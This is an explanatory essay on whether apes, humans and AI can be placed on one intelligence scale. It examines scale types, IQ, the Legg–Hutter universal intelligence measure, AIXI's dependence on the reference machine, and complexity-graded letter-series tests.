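# Measuring the intelligence of animals, humans and machines on one scale

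## What it takes to compare the sizes of two gaps in intelligence

Psychologists, zoologists and computer scientists measure intelligence mostly with different tools. People take IQ tests, apes search for hidden food, and AI systems work through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A smaller body of research tries to put animals, humans and machines on a single scale. It has produced, among other things, a mathematical definition of intelligence, test batteries that both apes and children take, statistical factors that many test scores share, ratings like those used in chess, and scales whose unit is an hour of skilled human work. These researchers usually mean by intelligence something close to the working definition in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), which is a capacity to use information to reach many different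 goals in many different surroundings.

A common scale matters most in the debate over superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest. People in that debate often draw a line from apes through humans to superintelligence and argue about the distances along it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the gap between such an AI and an average person might be roughly like the gap between that person and a beetle or a worm. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky draws all of humanity, from the village idiot to Einstein, as a narrow band. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* argues for a much wider band. Its evidence includes Shockley's 1957 finding that the top researchers in a laboratory often produce at least ten times as much as the least productive, and the roughly forty years that chess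 programs took to go from a rating of 1300 to 2800.

The central question is whether the gap between a superintelligence and humans would be larger or smaller than the gap between humans and apes, but the disputants do not share a unit for measuring these gaps. AI Impacts switches between performance on tasks people care about and the difficulty of building a machine that performs that well, and concedes that no general measure is meaningful across the whole space of possible minds. Even if, contrary to Chilson and Schwitzgebel, so many abilities could be reduced to one quantity without arbitrary weighting, ranking apes, humans and a superintelligence would not show which gap is larger.

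### Four kinds of scale

A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone can measure a human sensation such as loudness, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) traced the disagreement to the word "measurement". He argued that people assign numbers to things under different rules, and that the rule determines which arithmetic on the numbers is meaningful. The type of scale depends on how all its numbers can change at once while the scale still serves its purpose.

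| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things belong together | Any swap of labels | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Who ranks above whom | Any change that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | The sizes of differences as well | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
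| Ratio | Proportions as well, from a true zero | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate ways to record a length. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) uses them to explain Stevens's principle that a statistic is fit for use only if it still holds when we switch from one legitimate set of numbers to another. A table twice as long as a desk in inches is also twice as long in centimetres. But a day at 20 °C is not "twice as hot" as a day at 10 °C, because in Fahrenheit the temperatures are 68 and 50.

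Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, like the scale of mineral hardness, though he added that they are attempts to approximate interval scales. He did not want to stop psychologists from averaging ordinal scores, since the practice was often useful, but he warned that the averages are wrong to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Comparing the sizes of two gaps depends entirely on the sizes of those steps.

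### The gap ratio

Let A stand for the ape's score, H for the human's and S for the superintelligence's. The gap ratio divides the upper gap by the lower one:

gap ratio = (S − H) / (H − A)

A value above 1 means that the superintelligence stands further above humans than humans stand above apes. A value below 1 means the reverse.

On an interval scale, the ratio of two gaps stays the same when the unit and zero point change. Such a change replaces every score x with ax + b, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. The constant b cancels when we subtract one score from another to get each gap, and a cancels when we divide one gap by the other.

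The gap ratio is worthless on an ordinal scale, because such a scale fixes only the order of the scores. Suppose a test gives the ape 1, the human 10 and the superintelligence 50. The gap ratio is 40 divided by 9, or about 4.4. Taking the base-10 logarithm of each score gives 0, 1 and about 1.7. The order is the same, but the gap ratio falls to 0.7, and the larger gap is now the one between human and ape. Squaring the original scores also keeps the order but raises the ratio to about 24. The ratio can be made to equal any positive number r, since scores of 0, 1 and 1 + r keep the order and give a gap ratio of r.

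A true ratio scale removes that freedom, but we still have to choose whether to measure a gap as a difference or a ratio. Suppose the ape's score of 1, the human's 10 and the superintelligence's 50 count problems solved in a day, so that zero means none. The upper gap is larger as a difference, because the superintelligence solves 40 more problems than the human, who solves only 9 more than the ape. It is smaller as a ratio, because the superintelligence solves five times as many problems as the human, who solves ten times as many as the ape. With the ape at 1 and the human at 10, the two measures give opposite answers for every superintelligence score between 19 and 100. Above 100, the upper gap is larger by both measures.

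Someone who thinks of gaps as proportions can still use the gap ratio by taking logarithms of the scores first, since logarithms turn equal proportions into equal differences. Stevens allowed that step only on ratio scales, which have a true zero. Without one, it is meaningless to say that one mind is "five times" another. In the example, adding 100 to each score, which an interval scale permits, leaves the difference version at 4.4 but raises the logarithmic version from 0.7 to about 3.6.

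### Why ability has no obvious unit

Length has a unit because anyone can lay rods end to end. Two metre rods laid this way make two metres wherever on the line one starts, so counting copies of a single rod gives both a unit and a zero. Weights on a pan add up in the same way. But *Models*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains that nobody can combine the abilities of two people, or of two AI models, into a third ability that equals their sum. For example, ten students who can each solve a quadratic equation do not add up to one student who can prove a hard theorem.

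Stevens thought that physical addition mattered less than many people supposed. Temperatures can't be physically added, but thermometer makers mark equal degrees where a substance expands by equal volumes, which gives an interval scale. The best-known indirect way to measure ability uses item response models, which estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a forum essay on AI measurement, speculates that intelligence may still lack a theory that would do for it what thermodynamics did for temperature. Without such a theory, the people who build a test choose the spacing of its scale.

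### School tests on different scales

The choice of scale can decide the result of a study. An influential finding about American schools is that the gap in reading scores between black and white pupils is modest when they enter kindergarten and widens sharply by third grade. In *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3*, the economists Bond and Lang (2012) asked how much of that widening would remain on a different scale.

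They start with a simple example of four children and three skills that are always learned in the same order, such as reciting the alphabet, recognising letters and reading. In one pair, the children have zero and two skills, and in the other they have one and two. If each skill counts for one point, the pairs' averages differ by about 0.6 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely scores spread). If the first skill is worth almost nothing, the gap vanishes, and if the second is worth almost nothing, the gap rises to about 1.15. A year later, every child has gained exactly one skill. On the one-point-per-skill scale the gap has not changed, but on another scale it has fallen from 1.15 to 0, and on a third it has risen from 0 to 1.15.

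Bond and Lang then analyzed two large American surveys. One used the Peabody Individual Achievement Test, and the other, the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, used its own reading test and provided data on 11,414 pupils. They searched for the order-preserving changes of scale that would make the black-white gap grow least and most from kindergarten to third grade. The table shows the gap as the average white score minus the average black score, in standard deviations.

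| Reading test | Scale | Kindergarten | Third grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peabody | Original | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| Peabody | Least growth | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Peabody | Most growth | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| Peabody | Best link between early tests | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Longitudinal Study | Original | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Longitudinal Study | Least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| Longitudinal Study | Most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 |
| Longitudinal Study | Best link between first and last test | 0.47 | 0.73 |

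Changing the scale doesn't change the order in which children rank, but it can change how the gap between them appears to grow or shrink. Depending on the scale, the same answers on the Peabody test can support the conclusion that the gap more than doubles or that it nearly disappears.

The extreme Peabody scales look like staircases, with long flat stretches and sudden jumps, and one can object that a computer search for extremes is bound to find such strange scales. Bond and Lang reply that a test with cut-offs for "proficiency" has much the same shape. They also tried a less contrived rule, choosing the scale on which scores from an earlier test correlate best with scores from a later one. In the resulting "best link" rows, the gap grows on one of the two tests but not on the other. By one report, specialists in educational measurement who heard about the work were split between "that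 is deeply disturbing" and "that cannot be important".

For most purposes the second camp may be right, since many findings do survive a change of scale. But a comparison of apes, humans and superintelligence is less likely to survive one than a comparison of school grades. Bond and Lang had thousands of children of similar ages answering the same questions, and some kindergartners already outscored some third-graders. The three minds in the gap ratio are far apart, with few test-takers between them whose scores could help determine the distances.

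### IQ is a rank

IQ points come from ranks, so they don't supply the missing unit, even though people talk about them as they talk about centimetres. Test-makers give the questions to a large sample of people, put the raw scores in order, and convert them to fit a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Macmillan's textbook figure *Standardized scoring of Wechsler IQ tests* shows about 68 percent of scores between 85 and 115 and about 95 percent between 70 and 130. Someone who outscores about 84 percent of people of the same age therefore gets 115, and someone who outscores about 98 percent gets 130, however many more right answers it takes to get from 100 to 115 or from 115 to 130.

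Some testers treat IQ scores as an interval scale. RIOT IQ's *Understanding IQ Scores* (2025), from a test vendor, denies that a score of 140 represents double the intelligence of a score of 70, but treats averages and differences of scores as meaningful. The step from 85 to 100 does equal the step from 130 to 145 in the sense that each covers one standard deviation of a bell curve. But the test-makers imposed that curve, so the two steps are equal by stipulation, as *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out. If the test-makers had chosen a lopsided curve, the same answers would have put the same people at different distances from one another.

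Converting rank into an IQ score works only within the human population. Bostrom imagined that someone had established that a future AI would have an IQ of 6,455, and asked what anyone would then know. That score would lie about 424 standard deviations above the human average. The highest scorer among eight billion people would get roughly 195, so no living person's rank corresponds to a higher score. Apes have no meaningful place in the ranking either. The gap ratio requires scores for an ape, a human and an AI, and IQ supplies only the human one.

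Bostrom himself questioned how useful an AI's IQ score would be. IQ scores are useful for people because those with an IQ of 130 more often excel at school and in demanding jobs than those with an IQ of 90. Nobody has such data for an AI, which might have special-purpose algorithms for typical test questions and little other ability. Chilson and Schwitzgebel similarly argue that although language models already beat the average person on IQ tests, solving such puzzles is linked to wider ability only within one species, at best.

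*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a forum post, criticizes talk of "IQ 3000" in debates on AI by tying IQ to the logarithm of the computing power used to train an AI. It estimates that the human range, about 90 IQ points, corresponds to a roughly hundredfold difference in computing power. At that rate, an IQ of 3,000 would need about 10^64 times as much computing power as an IQ of 100, which may exceed what physics allows. This conversion gives the figure a meaning in terms of computing power, but tying IQ to computing power directly, without the logarithm, would give entirely different gaps.

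### Four requirements

A measure that could settle which gap is larger has to satisfy four requirements.

Animals, humans and AI must all take the same test. If researchers compare apes with humans by having them find hidden food, and humans with AI by giving them mathematics problems, the gap ratio divides points on one test by points on another. The choice of test can also reverse a ranking and put the same AI above or below an ordinary person. *Let’s stop making “Intelligence scale” graphs with humans and AI* gives the example of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, which wrote working code and handled dozens of languages but produced 401 words when its user asked for exactly 269.

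All the levels being compared must fall between the test's floor and ceiling, the lowest and highest levels it can register. AI Impacts notes that a third of the entrants in one round of the Putnam competition, a university mathematics contest, scored zero, so their scores don't show how they differed. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that when people and AI both score perfectly, a test cannot separate human from strongly superhuman performance. Either limit distorts the gap ratio. For the scores 1, 10 and 50, a ceiling of 20 would lower the ratio from 4.4 to 1.1, and a floor of 5 would raise it to 8.

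A unit must represent the same difference in intelligence everywhere on the scale. Counting correct answers does not guarantee this, because whoever writes the questions decides how many to include at each level of difficulty. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. If a model's score rises by 20 percentage points, it has solved 60 more problems. It may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have acquired one skill that 60 similar problems require. An observer cannot distinguish between these explanations from the score alone.

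The number must also have a known link to success outside the test. *Superintelligence 8* discusses a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticised Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence brings a correspondingly large gain in power. Football shows that such a link need not be proportional. The essay on the missing y-axis observes that Zinedine Zidane did not run ten times faster than a typical professional or kick the ball ten times harder, yet earnings and championships can separate the best players from the rest by orders of magnitude. The gap between Zidane and a typical professional can therefore be small or enormous, depending on whether one measures physical ability or success.

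Economists have tried to build the link into the scale itself. In *The Black–White Education Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, Bond and Lang (2018) replaced each test score with the average amount of education that children with that score eventually reached. After correcting for measurement error, they found no racial component in how the gap evolved over the first eight years of school. Tying scores to an outcome gives the unit a meaning, but someone still has to choose the outcome and its form. In their earlier paper, Bond and Lang note that a scale tied to wages differs from one tied to the logarithm of wages. They call the choice essentially a welfare judgement about whether an extra thousand dollars or an extra ten percent counts the same for everyone.

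## The universal intelligence measure of Legg and Hutter

Most tests contain whatever tasks their makers chose. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to remove that choice by including every task that a computer program could pose. Their measure gives any agent, such as a fly, a person or a chess program, a single number for how well it would do across all of them. They wanted an absolute number because an IQ only compares a person with a group, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

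Legg and Hutter began with definitions of intelligence by psychologists and AI researchers, about 70 according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). From these they drew one sentence: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their formula defines each part of that sentence mathematically.

### Agents, environments and rewards

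In the formal theory, an agent is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment is a rule that takes the same history and gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, where a reward is a number from 0 to 1. The theory places no limits on what goes on inside the agent, so a person pressing buttons on a keyboard counts as an agent.

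Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game in which someone tosses two coins each round and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A right guess earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns nothing. If the coins are fair, always guessing one head wins half the rounds, while always guessing zero or always guessing two wins a quarter. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess.

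Legg and Hutter use rewards instead of instructions because a tester can explain a goal to a person but not to a dog or to an arbitrary program. They took the idea from animal trainers, who use food to show an animal what they want. They acknowledge the drawback that an agent may fail either because it can't do the task or because it hasn't worked out what the task is. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adds that rewards are hard to define precisely in practice. Some theorists would place the reward inside the agent instead, but then nobody can measure it directly.

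The next step is to add up the rewards. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round, while another spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Which agent did better depends on how much later rewards count. A fixed discount rate would settle this, but somebody would have to pick the rate, and it would limit how far ahead an agent needs to plan. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards cannot total more than 1. An agent's value in an environment, written V, is the total reward it can expect there, so V always lies between 0 and 1.

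### Weighting environments by their simplicity

There are infinitely many such environments, even if we keep only the computable ones, whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. They can't all count equally, because infinitely many equal weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter therefore give more weight to simpler environments.

Legg and Hutter's justification is Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what we have seen. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth, but a tester would mark 58 wrong.

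Legg and Hutter measure simplicity with Kolmogorov complexity, written K. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen computer, which they call the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. For a string recording a trillion random coin tosses, there is almost certainly no program much shorter than the string itself. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

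An environment of complexity K receives a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves its weight. One that needs 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 11 bits gets 1/2,048. The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek letter upsilon, is the weighted sum over all the environments μ:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The weights add up to no more than 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. Each weight depends on how complex the environment is, which can differ from how hard it is. For example, a complex environment might give the full reward whatever the agent does, so even an agent that does nothing would get a perfect result there.

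Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score, since chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue does badly nearly everywhere else. A crude program that records which actions brought rewards and mostly repeats the best ones scores higher. It scores higher still if it also remembers the previous step, and higher again if it plans two steps ahead. Legg and Hutter admit that it is usually difficult to prove which of two more complex agents scores higher.

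Legg and Hutter also don't know where a human would rank. People should do well in extremely simple environments, but much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and Legg and Hutter wonder whether some learning algorithms might match or beat a person. They give no score for an ape. The theory therefore defines each score in the gap ratio exactly but supplies none of them.

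The measure also ignores how much computation an agent uses. Legg and Hutter argue that we wouldn't call a rat with human problem-solving ability more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. By the same reasoning, a superintelligence would not score lower because it owed its success to a vast data centre.

### AIXI, the top of the scale

A theoretical agent called AIXI has the highest possible score on this scale. Hutter defined AIXI in 2000, and he and Legg later derived their measure from it.

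AIXI treats every computable environment as a possible description of its world and gives each one a starting probability of 2^(−K). After each observation, it raises the probability of the environments that predicted the observation well and lowers the rest. It then works through all possible futures in all the remaining environments and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

No agent can beat AIXI's score because AIXI maximises the same weighted average that the measure calculates. Another agent can still beat it in a particular environment. A chess program, for example, can do better at chess because it doesn't have to find out which game it is playing. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states more generally that an agent gets the highest possible score if and only if it acts optimally given the starting probabilities that the measure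 uses as weights.

A scale with a maximum limits the gap ratio. Suppose an ape scores 0.2, a human 0.6 and AIXI 0.9. A superintelligence could then be at most 0.3 above the human, who is 0.4 above the ape, so the gap ratio could never exceed 0.75. If humans are more than halfway from apes to AIXI, every possible superintelligence is closer to humans than humans are to apes. This could be true, since short programs contribute most to the sum and people should do well in the simplest environments. But it also depends on how well apes do in those environments and how much weight the environments carry.

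Nobody can calculate these scores, even in principle. To find the complexity of an environment, we would have to show that no program shorter than the one we have describes it. Some of the shorter programs run on without producing an answer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. We can therefore find a short program for an environment but never be sure that it is the shortest. AIXI is uncomputable for the same reason. Even if we knew every complexity, working through every possible future would take far too long.

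Legg and Hutter reply that a definition can be useful without being a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although no finite set of checks can rule out every regularity. Researchers have built related practical tests that sample environments or simple patterns and weight them by approximate complexity.

### How the reference machine sets the gap

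The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a built-in command for chess, the chess environment has a very short program and therefore a large weight.

Computer scientists usually consider this harmless because of the invariance theorem. Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other by first running a translator program, so changing the reference machine changes the complexity of a string or program by at most the length of the translator. This limit is the same however long the string or program is, and a difference of a few hundred bits hardly matters for a very long string.

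These constants greatly affect the weights, because adding a constant to an environment's complexity multiplies its weight by a fixed factor. A translator of only 10 bits can change a weight by a factor of 1,024. The table shows how this can change the gap ratio in a made-up world with only two environments.

| | Ape | Human | Machine | Gap ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A alone | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 3.5 |
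| Environment B alone | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| A weighted 0.8, B weighted 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 1.4 |
| A weighted 0.2, B weighted 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.26 |

The machine scores higher than the human and the human scores higher than the ape in both environments, so every choice of weights gives the same ranking. The gap between machine and human is larger than the gap between human and ape only if environment A has more than about 71 percent of the weight. A one-bit difference in program length can change which gap is larger. If the shortest program for A is two bits shorter than the one for B, A has four times the weight of B, and the machine-human gap is 1.4 times the human-ape gap. If it is only one bit shorter, A has twice the weight, and the ratio is 0.89.

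Legg and Hutter knew that agents' relative scores could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the choice was limited to simple reference machines, and they found that the ranking of their simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices. But the example shows that the ratio of the gaps between scores can change even when the ranking stays the same.

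### How bad a reference machine can be

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how much the scores can change with the choice of reference machine. They used a slightly different version of the measure, with discounted rewards, and looked for reference machines that would make AIXI behave as badly as possible.

In their main construction, Leike and Hutter start with any fixed way of behaving that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing. They define an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent sticks to this behaviour, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. Then they choose a reference machine on which this environment has a very short program. An AIXI built on that machine starts out believing that any departure will probably end its rewards for good, so it does nothing as long as it expects even a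 small reward for doing nothing. It never learns that departing is safe, because it could learn this only by departing. Leike and Hutter call this set of starting probabilities a dogmatic prior.

It follows that an AIXI built on one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when the weights come from another machine. Any computable behaviour also scores arbitrarily close to the maximum on some machine, so an agent that does nothing can get nearly the highest intelligence score. For agents with a limited lifetime, there is a machine on which all agents get the same score. On that machine both gaps are zero, so the gap ratio is undefined.

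Another of Leike and Hutter's examples is an environment where the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", where every reward is 1, or to "hell", where every reward is 0. They give this environment 99.9 percent of the weight, so every agent that always makes the same first choice scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. If the human and the superintelligence happen to choose heaven and the ape hell, the gap ratio is at most about 0.001. If only the superintelligence chooses heaven, the ratio is more than 990.

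Bill Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) had already described the problem in general form. By choosing a suitable reference machine, we can bring any agent's score as close as we like to its result in any single environment. In the two-environment example, the choice of machine alone could make the gap ratio roughly 3.5 or 0.14.

Leike and Hutter themselves call these contrived machines unnatural, and one can object that nobody would use them, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. They consider requiring short translators in both directions between the chosen machine and some standard one. This would rule out the worst cases, since a machine that favours one elaborate way of behaving needs a long description on an ordinary computer. But someone would still have to choose the standard machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid this choice by giving more weight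 to machines that other machines can imitate easily. He looked for a set of weights that would stay stable under this rule, but no such set exists.

These proofs concern the worst reference machines and don't show how much the gap ratio would differ between, say, two ordinary programming languages. It might differ far less than in a world with two environments, because a language's peculiarities could partly cancel out over many environments. Nobody can check this, because the scores can't be calculated. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is a relative theory that depends on the reference machine, though it "may still serve as a gold standard for AI".

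### Attempts at repair

One way to avoid depending on the choice of reference machine is to judge an agent only by its long-run performance. Leike and Hutter point to an agent called BayesExp, which adds extra exploration to AIXI's method. Whatever the reference machine, BayesExp's average performance eventually approaches the best still possible from the situation it has reached. But an agent can also meet this standard by entering a trap, where even the best possible performance is poor. And because an agent either meets the standard or fails it, the standard can't measure how much two agents differ in intelligence.

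*Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (Alexander and Hutter, 2021) extends the measure to include punishments, which count as negative rewards. On reference machines with certain symmetries, the scale then has a natural zero, and an agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0. Agents can also have negative scores. But the gap ratio does not depend on where the zero lies, and different machines with the required symmetries could still assign different weights.

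*Intervention Complexity as a Canonical Reward and a Measure of Intelligence* (McCane, 2026) addresses where the rewards come from. In the original theory, someone has to specify the rewards for each environment from outside. McCane derives them from the environment itself and a resource that the agent has to use, such as program length, running time or energy. This replaces one arbitrary choice with another, because each resource gives a different reward. The measure can be computed efficiently if the resource is the number of actions, but if it is program length, the measure is in general uncomputable, like the original measure.

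McCane also proposes measuring intelligence with two numbers, one for how well an agent performs compared with the best possible performance and one for how quickly it improves with experience. A comparison of apes, humans and a superintelligence would then have two gap ratios. The gap between apes and humans might be larger than the gap between humans and the superintelligence on one measure and smaller on the other.

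A more radical response is to give up complexity. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) takes Leike and Hutter's result as a sign that complexity is a property of how we describe a thing, not of what the thing does. It proposes measuring intelligence by how few examples an agent needs to generalise correctly. Two agents could differ greatly in universal intelligence but only slightly in the number of examples they need.

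### Can anyone weigh one environment against another?

Some philosophers see the choice of reference machine as one instance of a wider problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel understand intelligence in nearly the same way as Legg and Hutter, but they object to summing performance across tasks into a single number. They argue that if someone sorts all mental tasks into types, gives each type a weight and calculates that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be another model that is about as plausible and yields a very different number.

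Chilson and Schwitzgebel also doubt that anyone can remove the human point of view from such a model. People can't sense electrical fields in water or communicate with dolphins by echolocation, and almost all human plans would fail in the deep sea. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, so one could ask why they aren't the standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that we should resist asking which kind of entity is smarter "and by how much".

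Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, call this view pluralism. They contrast it with realism, which holds that intelligence is a single capacity that all intelligent systems have to some degree. They argue that the Legg–Hutter formula is realist because weighting environments and adding up the results assumes that success in one can be compared with success in another.

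Their example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by tracking how far and in which direction it has walked. This method works well in a featureless desert but would fail badly in a forest, where an animal needs to get around obstacles and can use landmarks. Pluralists conclude that there is no single best way to navigate. Realists reply that ants and people solve the same abstract problem, planning a path under uncertainty, by different means. The same laws of physics apply to very different things, so intelligence could have universal principles too.

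Pluralists answer that "path planning" is a description that human observers impose on the ant, and that the analogy with physics is circular. But pluralism has a drawback, as Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge. If any mental strategy that works in its own surroundings counts as intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and calling a species intelligent no longer distinguishes it from the others.

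Legg and Hutter have a more specific answer to the charge of arbitrariness. Their weights come from the theory of computation, which does not depend on any culture or species, and all the models of computation proposed so far have turned out to be equivalent. This is a good reply to the complaint that someone has to sort tasks into types, because the formula includes every computable task without sorting any. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about weights, because the weights depend on the lengths of programs, and these lengths differ even between equivalent computers.

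The dispute matters more for the gap ratio than for the ranking. By definition, a superintelligence greatly exceeds humans in virtually all areas of interest, so any weighting that favours those areas will put it on top. But even if realists are right that apes, humans and machines all face the same abstract problems, they still have to say how much each problem counts before comparing the gaps. Oldenburg and colleagues note that realism does not require a complete ranking, since different systems might be best under different limits on time or memory.

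### From human-level AI to the theoretical limit

The measure returned to the debate on superintelligence in June 2026, when Google DeepMind published *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long study of how AI might develop beyond the human level. The study, whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the Legg–Hutter score to describe a continuum of machine intelligence with three landmarks.

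The lowest is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which they define as a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence, or ASI, has to outperform large groups of human experts in virtually all areas. They imagine, for example, tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. The highest is universal AI, which is AIXI itself, and which real systems can only approach from below.

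Genewein and colleagues do not claim to compare the distances between these landmarks. They expect a "significant difference" in score between AGI and ASI, but they set no threshold for either and say that their use of the score is "not literal". Their continuum works as an ordinal scale with a known top. It has no landmark for apes, so there is no lower gap to compare with the upper one.

Legg and Hutter discuss several weaknesses of the measure. An average over all computable worlds may not be the right guide to success in ours, and the choice of reference machine may cause practical problems as well as theoretical ones. They mention the option of counting only tasks of current or future human interest. That would bring the score closer to what people mean by superintelligence, but a strict limit would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and someone would have to decide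 which tasks interest humans.

Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, which starts with no experience of the world. A fair comparison would therefore be between AIXI and the method used to train a language model, or between the finished model and an AIXI given the same training data. The same problem would arise in comparing an ape with a human. An adult of either species brings to any test years of learning and whatever evolution built into its brain, and the gap between them could depend on how much of that we count as intelligence and how much as a head start.

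## Tests built from the complexity of patterns

Nobody can calculate the Legg–Hutter score, but in 1998, nine years before it was published, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used related mathematics to build a test that people could take with a pencil. Their C-test consists of letter series like those in IQ tests, except that the difficulty of each series is calculated. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes the C-test as the only formal definition of intelligence that had so far produced a usable test.

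### Letter series graded in bits

*The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) gives sample items. The series a, d, g, j has difficulty 9. Each letter comes three places after the one before, so the next is m. The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has difficulty 12. It alternates between two simpler series, one running backwards (a, z, y, x) and one skipping every second letter (a, c, e), so the next letter is g.

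The difficulty of a series is its Kt, a variant of Kolmogorov complexity that the mathematician Leonid Levin devised. Kolmogorov complexity counts only the length of the shortest program that prints the series, while Kt also counts how long the program runs:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of [length of p + log₂(running time of p)] among all programs p that print x

The length is in bits and the running time is in computing steps. A 20-bit program that takes 1,024 steps comes to 20 + 10 = 30 bits. A 25-bit program that prints the same series in 8 steps totals 25 + 3 = 28 bits, so it gives the lower value.

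Kt is computable, unlike Kolmogorov complexity, because it counts time. Once we have a program that scores 28 bits, any better one must be shorter than 28 bits and finish in fewer than 2^28 steps, so a computer can check all the candidates. Levin described a general search method that tries all programs and gives the shorter ones more time. It finds the right program in at most about 2^Kt steps, so each extra bit of Kt doubles that limit.

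A series also needs a single best answer. The C-test excludes the series a, b, b, c, c, for example, because two rules of similar length fit it. If the nth letter appears n times, the next letter is c, but if every letter after a appears twice, it is d.

*A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (Hernández-Orallo, 2014) calculates the score by adding up the share of correct answers at each difficulty level h, each multiplied by h^e. The tester chooses the exponent e, which affects the gap ratio (the gap between machine and human scores divided by the gap between human and ape scores). Suppose an ape could solve every series up to difficulty 2, a human every series up to 8 and a machine every series up to 14. If all levels count equally (e = 0), the scores are 2, 8 and 14, and the gap ratio is 1. If levels count in proportion to their difficulty (e = 1), the scores are 3, 36 and 105,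 and the ratio is about 2.1. If each extra bit of difficulty halved the weight, as each extra bit of complexity does in the Legg–Hutter formula, the ratio would be 1/64.

Hernández-Orallo argues that hard problems should count at least as much as easy ones. If all levels of difficulty count equally, someone who can solve everything up to twice the difficulty gets twice the score, which is easy to interpret. But the weighting is a choice, and so is the reference machine, the computer on which the programs run. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015) acknowledges that difficulty measured this way always depends on that machine.

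The C-test's makers gave it to people in what they later called an amateur experiment, using series with difficulties from 7 to 14. Series below 7 looked trivial to them, and series above 14 were hard even for them. People did worse as the calculated difficulty rose, so it had some connection with what people find hard. Their results also correlated strongly with their scores on an IQ test.

### A student program that beat the average person

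In 2003 Sanghi and Dowe tried a computer program on ordinary IQ tests. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) describes the program as a third-year undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It had about 960 lines of code and a list of 25,143 words. It could fill in missing letters or numbers in a series and find prefixes or suffixes that complete words. On all other kinds of question, it received the score of a random guess. It still beat the human average of 100 on some of the tests.

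The program could also score slightly better than people on the C-test. It solved some series with a high calculated difficulty because it already contained routines for common types of series and did not have to search for the rule.

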